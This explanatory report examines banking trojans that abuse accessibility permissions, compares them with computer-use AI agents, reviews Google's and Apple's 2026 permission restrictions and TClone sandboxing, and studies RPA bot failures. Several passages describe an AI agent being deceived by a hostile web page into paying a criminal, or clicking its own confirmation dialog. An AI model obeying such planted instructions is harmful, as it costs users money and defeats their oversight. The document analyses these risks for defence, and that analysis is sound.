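The first confirmed case came in 2025. *Coyote in the Wild* (Peled, 2025) analyses a version of Coyote, a Windows banking trojan, that was targeting people in Brazil. Coyote compares the title of the active window with a list of banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. If nothing matches, it uses Microsoft's UI Automation to find the window's browser tabs and address bar, and compares the addresses there with the same list, in which Peled counted 75 addresses.

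Peled's detailed analysis shows that Coyote used UI Automation to find out which bank the victim had open. It does not support the summary's broader claim that Coyote used UI Automation to extract credentials. Coyote has other ways to steal passwords, such as recording keystrokes and displaying fake pages. Peled's employer, Akamai, had demonstrated that malware could also use UI Automation to read sensitive data and redirect a browser, but Peled did not observe Coyote using it for either.

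The reports of abuse are therefore true, but Coyote is not a Windows equivalent of PixStealer. Windows malware may have had less need for accessibility features because it could already spy on other programs in ways that Android's separation of apps makes difficult.

### What DVa measured

Most of this history comes from security companies that each examined one malware family. Xu and colleagues used a system they built, DVa, to compare thousands of samples in the same way.

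Malware may do nothing suspicious until it finds a bank app it can attack, and some samples download the attack code only then. DVa therefore makes a test phone respond as if about 37,000 popular apps were installed, imitates the events Android would send when someone opened each one, and records which apps the malware looks for. It then analyzes the malware's code to find sequences that read or operate those apps, without having to carry out every possible attack. Finally, it opens screens such as the uninstall page and checks whether the malware interferes.

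The researchers collected 9,850 samples from August to December 2022. At least five antivirus programs had flagged each sample, and each declared the accessibility permission. DVa identified target apps for 4,291 of them. It could not identify targets for most of the others because the criminals' servers no longer responded. The malware targeted 215 apps, including 159 banking apps. Only five were authenticator apps, but 3,022 samples targeted those five.

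Xu and colleagues looked for seven kinds of abuse. Six of them appeared among the 3,579 samples that targeted banking apps, and many samples combined several:

| Abuse aimed at banking apps | Samples | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stealing usernames and passwords | 3,296 | 92% |
| Stealing login codes | 2,444 | 68% |
| Dialling special phone-network codes | 2,067 | 58% |
| Hiding or deleting notifications | 1,930 | 54% |
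| Making transactions automatically | 755 | 21% |
| Faking phone calls | 340 | 10% |

The seventh kind, a ransom screen, was rare. Even in 2022, malware that could make a bank transfer by itself was in the minority, and most samples used the permission to steal information. The table probably misses some transfers that criminals made by hand, as Albiriox's renters can, because DVa looks for routines written for a particular app. DVa can also find routines that others have missed. Analysts had studied the Cerberus family extensively as a password stealer, but DVa found code in it for automatic transactions in 12 further apps.

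Most of the malware's code was for reading the screen. A typical technique used 19 calls to examine elements and about two to act on them, and techniques aimed at banking apps used 29 to examine elements. Pressing "Transfer" is easy once the software has found the button, but finding it took code tailored to each bank's app. A language model could take over the work of finding it.

About 92% of the samples also stopped the owner from withdrawing the accessibility permission through the phone's ordinary settings, and a similar share blocked attempts to inspect or uninstall the app.

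To check DVa's accuracy, the researchers analysed 20 samples by hand, two from each of ten large families, and compared their findings with published reports. DVa found 206 of 220 targets (94%), 53 of 55 instances of abuse (96%) and all 55 instances of self-defence. These results are good, but the test was small and the researchers chose samples whose servers were still running. DVa would do worse on malware that depends on a server that has shut down, as shown by the thousands of samples for which it identified no targets.

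### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A computer-use agent in a logged-in banking session has much the same ambient authority as PixStealer had, whether that authority comes from an accessibility permission, a browser or a program that moves the mouse.

Like this malware, an AI agent is hard to tell apart from the user, at least when it works on the user's own device, because the bank sees the right phone or computer and a valid session. An agent that runs on its maker's servers might connect from an unfamiliar address, and an honest company could have its agent identify itself, which no criminal would do. But the checks that missed PixStealer are unlikely to detect an agent that runs on the user's device and doesn't identify itself.

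Security software faces a related problem in telling malware from legitimate apps. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Accessibility Features* (2017, updated May 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack methods, suggests looking for accessibility services that monitor many different apps, to distinguish malware from single-purpose assistive software. A general-purpose AI agent would also monitor many apps, as TalkBack already does. Xu and colleagues manually inspected ten of the 945 samples that showed no targets for reasons unrelated to their servers. Six were ordinary utilities, such as file managers, that antivirus software had flagged.

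The comparison between malware and AI agents fails because their intent differs. Malware is hostile from the start, so its victim is in danger as soon as it has the permission. An agent with the same permission does harm only if it makes a mistake, if someone deceives it, or if someone with control over it misuses it. Nearly every sample in Xu and colleagues' study was included because antivirus companies considered it malicious, so the study cannot show how often well-meant software causes harm. Password managers have held the same permission on many phones, which suggests that broad access need not lead to theft. But they do a much narrower job than an AI agent and don't take instructions from what they find on the screen.

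These three routes to harm resemble malware to different degrees. An agent that misreads an invoice may pay the wrong amount or pay twice, but it is unlikely to pay a thief by accident, and an honest supplier can return the money. An agent that obeys instructions on a hostile web page is much more like PixStealer, because a criminal chooses the recipient. Misuse can be just as serious. A thief could instruct an agent on a stolen, unlocked laptop, or a dishonest maker could change how its agent behaves.

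A deceived agent would also save criminals some work. ToxicPanda's operators have to persuade each victim to install an app and grant it a dangerous permission, and many people presumably refuse. The user of an AI agent has already given it the access it needs, so the attacker has to fool the agent instead of the user. Past malware attacks don't show how easy that is.

Malware also differs from AI agents in how easily users can see and stop it. PixStealer covered the screen, and most of the samples in Xu and colleagues' study resisted removal, whereas makers of AI agents generally offer a live view and a way to stop the agent. The 20 people Fratantonio and colleagues tested were watching a screen that an attacker had altered to mislead them. Their failure to notice the attack is poor evidence about people watching an AI agent on an unaltered screen, who may miss things simply because they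 aren't paying attention.

Some malware now uses AI, so the technology no longer distinguishes malware from AI agents. *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs* (Arntz, 2026) describes RatHat, which uses AI to navigate infected phones. *ArcticRAT Android Malware Hides Banking Data Theft* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports on malware that uses xAI's Grok model to pick out security codes in stolen messages. RatHat and a commercial phone agent may find a button in similar ways but differ in whose instructions they follow.

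This history is good evidence for the API view that ambient authority lets a single failure do more damage. A credential that allowed payments only to known suppliers would have blocked PixStealer's transfer. But the existence of a payments API would not have stopped PixStealer, because it could still have used the screen. Banks have to keep their apps usable for people with screen readers, so malware will still be able to exploit this access even if every AI agent moves to an API. Those agents would, however, no longer need the same broad access, so an attacker who deceived one could do less with it.

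Supporters of the screen view can fairly object to being judged by what thieves do. A harder problem is that they treat the user's instruction as sufficient authority, even though the bank never sees it. PixStealer's victims had only asked it to collect some cashback, but the bank received what looked like a customer's order to transfer all the money in the account.

This history most strongly supports judging actions by their effects, because the payment was the only thing about PixStealer that looked wrong. A bank can question a transfer of the whole balance to a stranger without knowing whether a person, a trojan or an AI agent pressed the button. Jang and colleagues showed that a program able to click can approve its own requests, so a confirmation box on the same screen is weak protection against a deceived agent that can click it. The approval has to come from somewhere the agent cannot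 operate, such as the bank's own rules or a second device.

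## Whether the permission to act as the user can be narrowed

Google has been trying since 2017 to limit which Android apps can read and operate the rest of the phone. In November 2026, Apple began testing new limits on the Mac, partly because of AI agents. Both companies have made more progress in choosing which programs get this access than in limiting what those programs do with it.

### Google's retreat in 2017 and its second attempt

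In 2017, after malware had abused Android's accessibility API, Google tried to restrict which apps could use it. But developers of legitimate apps also used it, and they objected so strongly that Google backed down, according to XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service*. A strict rule could have taken the permission away from popular password managers and antivirus apps.

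Google returned to the problem in 2021 with a milder rule. By then, XDA Developers notes, it could recommend alternatives for many of the features developers had built with the API. The new policy still let ordinary apps use the API but put them in a separate category from accessibility tools, whose main purpose must be to support people with disabilities. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* lists screen readers and switch, voice and Braille input systems as examples. Antivirus programs, password managers, automation tools and assistants don't qualify as accessibility tools.

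Since 3 November 2021, the developer of an ordinary app made for Android 12 has had to fill in a declaration and get Google's approval before using the API. The developer must explain in the declaration why the app needs the access and what personal data it collects, and must send a video of the app's consent request, including what happens when the user refuses. The app must also display a separate notice about the data, and the user has to agree actively, for example by ticking a box.

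XDA Developers expected the policy to reduce abuse, but also to make some developers remove inventive features. Once a user agrees to the notice, the app has the same power over the phone as it had before the policy. The notice also relies on the developer to be honest. PixStealer, which was on Google Play that same year, gave its victims a false reason for requesting the permission.

### The rule against autonomous use

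Google's next change took effect on 28 January 2026, when Google Play prohibited any app that "autonomously initiates, plans, and executes actions or decisions" from using the API. In its *Preview* of the policy, Google describes this as a clarification of existing rules. It says the rule is needed because such apps can change settings without permission, get round Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge.

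An app may still follow a static script written by a person, in the form "if this happens, do that", provided the purpose is narrow and clear to the user. Verified accessibility tools may act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of helping disabled people. Every app must use a narrower API or permission instead of the accessibility API if one would do the job.

The rule almost exactly separates RPA bots, which could qualify, from computer-use agents, which could not. This is practical for Google's reviewers, because they can read a script in advance but cannot review a plan that an agent will make later in response to whatever is on the screen.

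But autonomy is a poor measure of danger. PixStealer was dangerous even though it followed a fixed script, and Google prohibits its kind of deception under a different part of the same policy. An AI agent that showed its user every payment and waited for approval would be much safer, but the autonomy rule would still exclude it. Supporters of the effect view could fairly complain that Google regulates how software chooses its actions because it has no good way to regulate the actions themselves.

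The main drawback is that companies that want to offer a general phone agent through Google Play cannot build it on the API that would let it work in every app. They depend instead on app owners to provide functions for agents, or on whatever other access Google offers.

### Advanced Protection

Android itself can also refuse an app the permission, even if a store has accepted the app. Advanced Protection, introduced in Android 16, is an optional mode for people who want stronger defences and will accept some inconvenience. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* describes a March 2026 test of a stricter version. In that version, with the mode on, Android revokes the accessibility permission for every app that isn't classified as an accessibility tool, and the user cannot grant it again.

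The testers tried an app that displays floating pop-ups around the phone's camera. They could not give it the permission on the Android 17 beta, although they still could on a phone with the stable version of Android 16. The only way to grant it on the beta was to switch off Advanced Protection altogether. Launchers and automation tools that rely on the permission also lose functions, as would an AI assistant that used it. Android Authority expected the final version of Android 17 to include the change.

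This is the strongest of Google's measures against accessibility malware, but it removes the permission rather than narrowing it. A user who trusts one automation app cannot exempt it.

### Apple's new settings for the Mac

macOS 27.2 has a single setting called Device Control and Data Access. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes Apple's description of what an app with this access can do, which includes sending email, monitoring the keyboard, recording the screen and controlling any app on the Mac.

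Apple's October 2026 warning about AI agents concerned a related permission, Full Disk Access, which lets an app read the user's files, messages, mail and browsing history. Apple wrote that "the risks associated with this level of access will grow substantially" as agents become more capable and autonomous. It promised that users would in future need to take "very explicit" action to grant this permission.

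Mac developers and reviewers had mixed reactions. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, Tsai (2026), who makes several Mac apps, objected that Full Disk Access was already too coarse. Tsai's spam filter needs only the user's mail, but the permission also exposes messages and browser history. Users also can't see what an app has done with the access. In *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, Voorhees (2026) dismissed Apple's claim that the permission exists for backup programs. Voorhees had granted it to launchers, a news reader and an American football game, but still considered the concern about agents well-founded.

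Apple revealed the details on 16 November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. It split the Device Control and Data Access setting in two. Accessibility is for assistive technology, and System & App Protection Override is for programs that control other apps or automate tasks. The second setting lets a user choose which apps a program may control, so an agent could have access to Mail but not to Messages.

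The user can still give a program control of everything. According to the Apple support document quoted in Heer (2026), *Apple Previews Restrictions to Full Disk Access Coming in MacOS*, such a program can see every window, including those in the background, and capture every keystroke. The user must first approve each kind of access in a large dialogue with a red "OK" button. Users can also require their approval each time a program needs access. An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another.

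Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that the limits apply only to new requests, so an agent that already has full control of a Mac will keep it. Makers of assistive technology can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a special approval that spares their new users the extra steps.

The wording drew complaints at once. In *System & App Protection Override*, Tsai (2026) could not find the list of apps that Apple's announcement described, and pointed out that macOS uses the word "control" for two different kinds of permission. The text under Accessibility still said that apps there can "control apps as if they were you", so it was hard to tell what Apple had separated. If an experienced Mac developer can't work out what a setting permits, most users won't know what they are approving.

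Other testers disliked the indicator. Pogorelec quotes one who understood the need for warnings but found it "super annoying" for apps that already had permission, such as those that arrange windows on the screen. Testers reported that they could not dismiss it. This is a problem for oversight because people soon stop noticing a sign that is always there. But users who hid the indicator would lose the warning if an agent started doing something they had not asked for.

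Peter Steinberger, who develops AI agents, complained that people had asked Apple for fewer alerts, so that agents could work unattended, and had received "new scary alerts" instead. He had a Mac with no personal data on it and still could not leave an agent to work there alone. The warnings protect very little on such a machine. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, judged the changes more favourably.

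Developers also have more to explain to their users. Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, notes that an app still cannot request specific folders or check which ones the user has allowed. It has to send users to the settings with written instructions and rely on them to choose the right folders.

The complaints above concern the second beta of macOS 27.3, and Apple may have changed some details since. Apple had not released 27.3 to the public by 7 December 2026, when it sent developers a release candidate, according to MacRumors' *macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers* (2026). A release candidate becomes the public version if nobody finds further bugs.

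A related change has already reached the public. In Apple Developer Forums' *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta*, an Apple engineer confirms that macOS 27.0 no longer lets company administrators use a management profile to grant an app the accessibility permission on all their employees' Macs, and points to a replacement. One team that looked into the replacement during testing complained on the same forums that it covered only some kinds of app and required a consent prompt when the app started. These restrictions inconvenience companies that need to install assistive software for their staff, but they also make it harder for an employer to give an agent control of someone's computer without that person knowing.

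### The operating system doesn't know what a click is for

An operating system has no information about what a click does inside an app, a problem Jang and colleagues described in 2014. This explains why Google and Apple have mostly limited which programs may click and where.

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent clicks "Download statement" and then "Confirm payment". To macOS, both are clicks on a button in a browser window. macOS could read the buttons' names in the element tree, but the bank's designer chose those names, and a button called "Continue" may open a summary on one page and send the money on another.

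Permissions to read data are easier to narrow than permissions to act. The Hacker News reports that Android 17 lets an app ask for only the phone numbers of contacts that the user selects. Android can offer this because it stores contacts in a standard form, with a specific field for the number. It has no comparable list of what every button in every app does, and app updates add new buttons.

Apple's decision to separate permissions by app is therefore sensible, and it would give the furniture maker some protection. If the agent could control the browser but not Messages, a criminal who deceived the agent would have more trouble reading login codes sent by text. The agent also couldn't send embarrassing messages to the firm's customers by mistake.

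This limit does very little inside the browser. The bank, the firm's webmail and the bookkeeper's personal accounts may all be open in the same program, and permission to control the browser covers all of them. A browser could make finer distinctions than macOS can, because it tracks which website each tab belongs to. But an agent confined to the bank's website could still pay the wrong person. Preventing that requires checking the recipient and the amount, which the bank can do but the operating system usually can't.

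Restricting an agent to chosen apps also doesn't prevent harmful combinations of permitted actions, such as the file leak that Zhu and Wang describe. Platform owners can enforce that restriction, but they have not shown that they can confine an agent to a task. App restrictions weaken the API view's argument about ambient authority for programs that do one modest job, such as a calendar. The argument remains strong for a bank account in a browser, where a scoped credential could limit whom the agent pays and how much.

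### How much of a desktop a task needs

Other researchers have tried to set limits by observing what programs use. *TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) compared the number of files and system calls available on an unrestricted desktop with the number that people and an AI agent needed for tasks from OSWorld. System calls are requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, for example to open a file or send data over the network.

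The unrestricted desktop offered more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files. For tasks such as using a browser or writing code, people and the agent used only about a quarter of the system calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were available. Most of what an agent could reach, including any private folders and stored passwords, was therefore irrelevant to its work.

TClone, the system that Huang and colleagues built, records which files, devices and system calls an application needs while a person uses it. An agent working in the same application may then use only what is on that list. The agent has no part in writing the list, so a web page that deceives the agent cannot get the agent to add to it. Linux's security features enforce the limits whether or not the agent behaves well.

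The lists are incomplete, because agents also run scripts and automation tools that people rarely touch. Limits are even harder to set for installing software or changing system settings, since these jobs can require unusual access almost anywhere on the computer. Huang and colleagues leave them to a separate policy. They report that a basic set of limits protects sensitive data in many application tasks, but their evaluation measures speed and memory use and does not count the harmful actions the limits stopped.

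TClone also gives the agent a working copy of the user's desktop, with its open windows and running programs. The user can keep the result if the work is good, or throw the copy away if the agent deletes the wrong folder. Copying a whole desktop is normally slow, and much of the research went into speeding it up. With TClone, agents finished tasks up to 1.9 times faster than with copies of a full virtual machine. TClone demonstrates what an operating system could do, but it depends on changes to the Linux kernel, so the bookkeeper can't install it on a Mac.

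These measurements are good evidence that agents have far more access to a computer than they need, but they are less useful for judging the danger of a particular action. Paying a thief requires much the same files and system calls as paying the timber supplier, so a list based on an honest payment would allow both. TClone also cannot reverse an email or a payment once the agent has sent it. Huang and colleagues suggest holding such actions until someone approves them, which again requires someone to recognise the action first.

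### Objections to the restrictions

Google Play's rules don't bind apps that people install from elsewhere. FluBot reached its victims through links in text messages, so its operators had no reason to fill in a declaration. Advanced Protection helps more because Android enforces it and, as The Hacker News notes, it also blocks apps from unknown sources. But users have to turn it on, and people who are easily persuaded to install a fake app are probably among the least likely to do so.

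App store rules are better suited to controlling AI agents than malware. Companies that make popular agents want to be on Google Play and would lose a lot if Google suspended their accounts. Even if only honest companies obey the rules, they are still useful against the risk that someone will deceive an honest company's agent.

Disabled people may have the most to gain from autonomous agents. The invoice payment takes about fifteen actions, which could exhaust someone who operates a phone with a single switch. That person might much prefer to give one instruction and check the result. Google's exemption permits such an agent, but only in an app designed mainly for disabled people. Google explicitly excludes a voice-activated assistant for the general public that also helps some people with motor impairments. A disabled user who wants a mainstream assistant therefore can't have it operate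 the phone through this API, and depends on a specialist developer to make something as good.

The exemption also leaves disabled users exposed to the original danger. An accessibility tool that plans its own actions has the same broad access as any other agent on the API, and a hostile page might manipulate it too. Yet Google excuses accessibility tools from the prominent notice that other apps must display, apparently because their purpose is obvious. This is reasonable for a program that reads the screen aloud, but less so for one that chooses which buttons to press. Apple's entitlement has a similar weakness because it lets assistive apps keep their earlier, simpler setup.

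Neither company could solve this by withdrawing the access, because some people can't use their devices without it. The extra protection would have to come from elsewhere. For instance, a bank could let any customer limit payments to new recipients, without needing to know whether the customer uses a screen reader, an agent or both.

Platform owners also have their own agents to promote. Google announced its screen automation for Gemini in February 2026, weeks after its ban on autonomous use of the accessibility API took effect. Apple included a new assistant, Siri AI, in macOS 27 in September, according to iClarified's *Apple Officially Releases macOS 27 Golden Gate [Download]* (2026), and was testing its new warnings two months later. A rival agent's maker could reasonably suspect that security was not the only motive for the ban and the warnings.

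The timing is weak evidence by itself. Google first tried to restrict the accessibility API in 2017, long before it had a Gemini agent to protect, and Apple's new settings also inconvenience window managers and other utilities that don't compete with Siri. But the restrictions give Google an advantage, because Gemini can operate the screen in selected apps, while a competitor on Google Play cannot use the accessibility API to do the same. Google and Apple would have a better answer to this objection if their own assistants had to follow the same rules. Siri would then display the same indicator as any other program that controls an app, and users could keep Gemini out of their banking app as easily as a competitor's agent.

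## Why automation bots break when screens change, and why some breaks go unnoticed

Fixed scripts, which Google still allows on Android, can also fail, because their authors cannot foresee every change to the screens they run on. Offices have had this problem with robotic process automation (RPA) bots for years. A bot that keeps running after a screen changes is worse for oversight than one that stops, because nobody knows it needs fixing.

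### How a bot finds a field

A bot that enters invoices has to find the "Amount" field each time it opens the form. It uses a selector, which software testers call a locator, to identify the field by its coordinates, appearance, name or place in the element tree. Each of these methods still works after some changes to the screen but fails after others.

| What the selector uses | A change that defeats it | What usually happens next |
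|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | A moved window, a new screen resolution or a notice at the top of the page | The bot clicks whatever is now at that spot |
| A stored picture | A new colour, font or icon | The bot stops, or picks something similar |
| A name or label | A renamed field | The bot stops |
| A place in the tree | A field added or removed earlier in the form | The bot stops, or uses a neighbouring field |

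Many bots depend on the screen's layout because recording a few clicks is an easy way to build them. In The Enterprisers Project's *When Robotic Process Automation (RPA) bots break*, Stephan Blasilli, who leads business transformation at an energy company, recommends having the bot search for a field's label instead. The article adds that the label may change in the next release.

A less obvious weakness of pictures is that searching for one returns a location even if the button has gone. *Visual Web Test Repair* (Stocco, Yandrapally and Mesbah, 2018) explains that the standard method slides the stored picture across the screen and returns the point where the two are most alike. Such a point always exists, so the paper's tool needed a separate check that the button was on the screen at all.

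The hidden identifier of a text box or button can change without any visible sign. In one version of PHP-Fusion, a program for managing websites, a text box had the identifier "user_name". Hammoudi (2016) found that the next version renamed it "AdminUsername", which was enough to break a recorded script (*Why Do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*). Some sites also generate identifiers automatically, so an identifier that a script relies on may later disappear.

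Names aren't always unique either. When several elements match, Selenium, a popular tool for automating browsers, takes the first. *Who's to Blame?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports that this element may be an invisible duplicate. Sites often keep such duplicates so that the same page can suit different screen sizes.

Selectors that identify an element by its position can match the wrong element when positions change. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) gives the example of a selector for the second item in the bar at the top of a website. That item was a button for phoning the company on the old site but is a "Support" button on the new one, and the selector still matches it.

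### Loud and silent failures

When a bot fails loudly, the run stops and reports an error, so someone learns that the bot needs repair. A silent failure is recorded as a success, and usually happens only if a selector still matches something.

Stocco and his co-authors show both an obvious break and an unnoticed one in a single update to AddressBook, a program for storing contacts. The login button looked the same in the new version, but the developers had built it from a different kind of element, so a script that searched for the old kind could not find it and stopped. The form for adding a contact also had extra boxes, so a script that found boxes by counting them typed the contact's company name into "Nickname", and no error appeared.

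The form accepted the company name because a nickname can be almost any text. If the script had typed it into a date field, the form would probably have rejected it. Mistakes are therefore most likely to be accepted when the value is plausible for the wrong field, such as a net amount entered where the gross amount belongs. An API with typed inputs would also accept that mistake.

Sometimes a wrong match leads to an error several steps later. Hammoudi describes a form for registering a student's car. When a developer removes the box for the student's name, a script that finds fields by counting them selects "Female" instead of "Male". The script stops only because it later checks for a warning about the missing name, and the warning never appears. Without that check, it could have continued with the wrong answer. Anyone investigating the error would also start at the missing warning, several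 steps after the wrong selection.

Timing can cause similar failures even when a screen's design hasn't changed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues tested a travel site where users pick two children's ages from separate menus. The first menu can briefly remain in the page's structure after it closes. A script searching for "7 years old" for the second child may find that entry in the first child's menu, which then vanishes before the click, and the run ends with an error. If the old menu had lasted slightly longer, the script might have changed the first child's age instead.

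Many testing tools now try to recover when a selector no longer matches. *AI-powered software testing tools* (2024) found that 32 of the tools it reviewed, or 57%, offer this "self-healing", in which the tool looks for an element with similar text, attributes or position. This works well if a developer has only changed the hidden identifier of a "Submit" button, and nobody has to repair the script. But if the tool picks the wrong element, a failure that would have raised an error goes unnoticed. Self-healing also doesn't help when a selector matches the wrong element, because the search starts only when nothing matches.

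Stocco and his co-authors tested this weakness. In their comparison, an earlier repair method based on page structure detected none of the 30 wrong matches. Their tool, Vista, compared every matched element with a picture from a correct run and repaired 25 of the 30. Recording those pictures made the scripts more than three times slower, which may be acceptable for an occasional test but less so for a bot that has many invoices to process.

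### How often recorded scripts break

The best measurements come from automated interface tests, which are scripts that developers use to check that a website still works after an update. These scripts find buttons and fields in much the same way as office bots do.

Hammoudi studied 453 versions of eight web applications. She recorded tests on the earliest version of each application and ran them on each later version in turn, noting every break and repairing the tests before continuing. She found 1,065 breakages, or about 2.4 per new version. Each application's collection eventually contained between 36 and 57 tests, so most tests survived most updates.

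Selectors caused almost 74% of the breakages. Those based on names, visible text and other attributes caused 50% of all breakages, and those based on positions in the tree caused 23%. Another 15% involved values, such as a missing menu option or a new required field. Unexpected or missing pop-up boxes caused 5%, and page loading and session time limits caused the rest. These shares also depend on how often the recording tool used each kind of selector, so they don't show that names are less reliable than positions.

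Zhang, Yao and colleagues found much higher failure rates over longer periods on large public websites. They started with Mind2Web, a research collection of tasks, such as booking travel or searching for a car, that people had carried out on 137 sites in mid-2023. They excluded 17 sites that had shut down or blocked automated visitors, then turned the longest task for each of the other 120 into a Selenium script.

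When the researchers ran the scripts in late 2024, all 120 failed. They repaired each one until it had worked at least twice, then ran them all again about six months later. By then, 98 of the 120 (81.7%) had broken again.

Just over half of those 98 failures came from what the researchers call incidental updates, small changes to a page that developers made as a side effect of other work. Some of these changes altered or removed identifiers that are supposed to stay stable for testing. Poorly chosen selectors caused 24 failures, and changes to the steps of a task caused 12. In five cases, the script's data was no longer suitable, as can happen with a fixed travel date. Various technical problems caused the other seven.

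The rate is so high partly because the scripts are long, and every extra step is another place where a script can break, just as it is another place where an agent can make a mistake. If each step had an independent 90% chance of surviving six months, a five-step script would have a 59% chance of lasting that long, and a 16-step script about 19%. The researchers chose the longest task on each site to find as many kinds of problem as possible, so a typical script should last longer than theirs did.

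They also asked OpenAI's o3 model to repair the 98 broken scripts, and it succeeded with 81. They counted a repair as successful if any of up to five suggestions got the script past the step where it had stopped. This is a reasonable test of whether AI can save maintenance work, but it is weaker evidence that the repaired scripts do the right thing, because a script can also get past a step by clicking the wrong button.

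Some other figures on broken scripts are harder to interpret. *ReproBreak* (2026) cites a finding that up to 75% of Selenium test files changed every nine commits (saved batches of changes). But it notes that developers sometimes replace a working selector as a precaution, so a changed file doesn't always mean a broken script. Hammoudi and the Waterloo researchers avoided this problem by running the scripts.

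None of these studies gives a good estimate of how often silent failures occur. Stocco and his co-authors looked for them among 733 selector breakages in four web applications and found none. The selector matched the wrong element in only 4% to 5% of the breakages, and every one of those mismatches eventually stopped the test.

This is encouraging, but their method started from scripts that had stopped, so it could easily have missed scripts that made a wrong click and still ran to the end. The share of wrong matches is also low partly because a script that cannot find its button has nothing else to try. An AI agent can look for another button, and the results may be better or worse.

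### How far tests resemble office bots

A recorded test and an RPA bot both work through a list of steps, each with an action, a selector and sometimes a value to type, so they should break for similar reasons. They may break at very different rates, though, and the Waterloo figure of 81.7% is not a failure rate for office bots.

The Waterloo study probably exaggerates how often bots break. Large shopping and travel sites change constantly, without consulting the people who automate them. A company's accounting program may change only a few times a year, and the company can often choose when to install an update. Many office bots also do shorter tasks than those in the study.

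However, tests probably understate how often bots fail silently. A test exists to find faults, so it usually checks what appears on the screen after an action. A bot can do its job without such checks, though its developer may include them. Tests also tend to reuse the same invented data, while a bot receives new invoices every day, some with missing or unusual entries that its developer never considered.

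The studies also provide little evidence about bots that rely on coordinates or images, which companies may need for old desktop programs and remote-desktop windows. Hammoudi excludes tools that work from images. Clicking at fixed coordinates never produces a "not found" error, so bots that do this may well fail silently more often than the tests in these studies did.

### Changes that nobody mentions to the bot's owner

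The people who change a screen often don't know that a bot uses it. In TechTarget's *Effective QA practices for RPA bot maintenance*, John Cottongim, chief technology officer of the automation company Roots Automation, says bot failures almost always stem from a lack of communication between people. The article's examples include a worker who changes a report in the business software SAP and a team that redesigns the staff portal. Both changes are reasonable, and people who use those screens adjust in a few minutes.

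An audit of the US General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, supports part of this account. *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, examined the security plans for 16 computer systems that bots used. GSA's policy required each plan to list those bots, but none of the 16 fully complied, and seven did not mention bots at all. A developer who checked one of those seven plans before redesigning a screen would not have learned that bots used the system and that someone should be warned.

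A second problem is that bot logs commonly record which steps a bot completed, but not whether the result was right. The entry "Typed 4,200 and clicked Save" would be accurate even if the number went into the wrong field. TechTarget recommends monitoring how often each bot ran, how long it took and how many errors it had. Managers need those figures to spot obvious failures, but the figures can all look normal when a bot types into the wrong field.

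Staff doing the work by hand might notice that a supplier's bill looks too small, but after a bot takes over, fewer people see the individual records. Mirispelakotuwa reviews research suggesting that employees gradually lose their understanding of an automated process and then struggle to handle errors when the bot fails. The evidence comes mostly from interviews and case studies, so it shows how this can happen but not how common it is.

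### What public audits found

The clearest public account of poor bot monitoring concerns the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD reported in March 2022 that it was using 14 bots, which saved 13,644 hours of work a year. HUD's Office of Inspector General asked the offices that were supposed to be using them and found only seven distinct bots in use, which saved about 1,015 hours (*HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective*, 2023).

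The central IT office at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) didn't know that at least two bots were not working, or that another was doing real work in a system meant for development and testing. The software could keep central logs of every bot's activity, but it wasn't storing them, and neither HUD's officials nor the contractor who ran the system had realised. HUD therefore had no central record of how often its bots ran or failed.

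One bot in use also gave inaccurate results, according to its user, whose office was considering doing the work by hand again. This is the closest these audits come to documenting a silent failure, although the user had noticed the problem and the inspectors do not say what caused it. Elsewhere in the report, they say that differences between the computers used for development and those used for real work caused significant problems when HUD released some bots.

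GSA had a much larger programme, with 119 active bots in December 2022, and stricter written rules. Its policy called for monitoring that would raise an alert if a bot read or moved more data than it should. The employees who ran the bots had to review the bots' logs every week, and GSA had to review each bot once a year. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General, GSA never built the monitoring, never gave those employees access to the logs and did not complete the annual reviews.

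Managers told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic. In February 2023, during the audit, GSA removed all three from its policy without first fully assessing what should replace them. The managers may have been right about the weekly reviews, since reading logs is tedious and may not reveal a wrong result.

GSA disputed the auditors' warning that a bot could damage thousands of records before anyone noticed. It replied that its controls prevent a bot from deleting or overwriting data "unless specifically programmed to do so". Those controls protect against some accidents, but as described, they would still allow a bot programmed to overwrite one field to overwrite another if its outdated selector now matches the wrong field.

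The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) found that GSA had acted on an earlier audit's recommendations to measure whether its bots perform as intended and what they cost. But the office lists four of the seven recommendations from the 2024 security audit as open, including the one on monitoring.

Neither audit of bot controls gives a failure rate, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for how often office bots fail, whether or not anyone notices. General claims come mainly from people who sell bots or maintain them for customers. Mika Vainio-Mattila, whose company Digital Workforce does both, told The Enterprisers Project that bots need more maintenance than traditional IT systems, but the article gives no numbers. Even a vendor's own count would probably miss many failures, because customers can't report the ones they don't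 notice.

### An invented example: 400 invoices a day

Suppose a wholesaler's bot copies 400 invoices a day from a purchasing website into the firm's accounts, taking the amount owed from the sixth column of a table. The website then adds a "Discount" column, which appears only for suppliers that offer a discount and pushes the amount owed into the seventh column. These suppliers send 3% of the invoices, and for each of those invoices the bot now enters the discount as the amount owed.

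Each day, the bot makes 12 wrong entries but records 400 successes. If the firm first compares its accounts with its suppliers' statements after 20 working days, it will find 240 errors. By then, the firm may have underpaid many of those suppliers.

If the bot had searched for a column called "Amount owed" and the update had renamed that column, the bot would have stopped at the first invoice. Staff might have had to type 400 invoices by hand that day, but they would have had no wrong entries to trace and correct.

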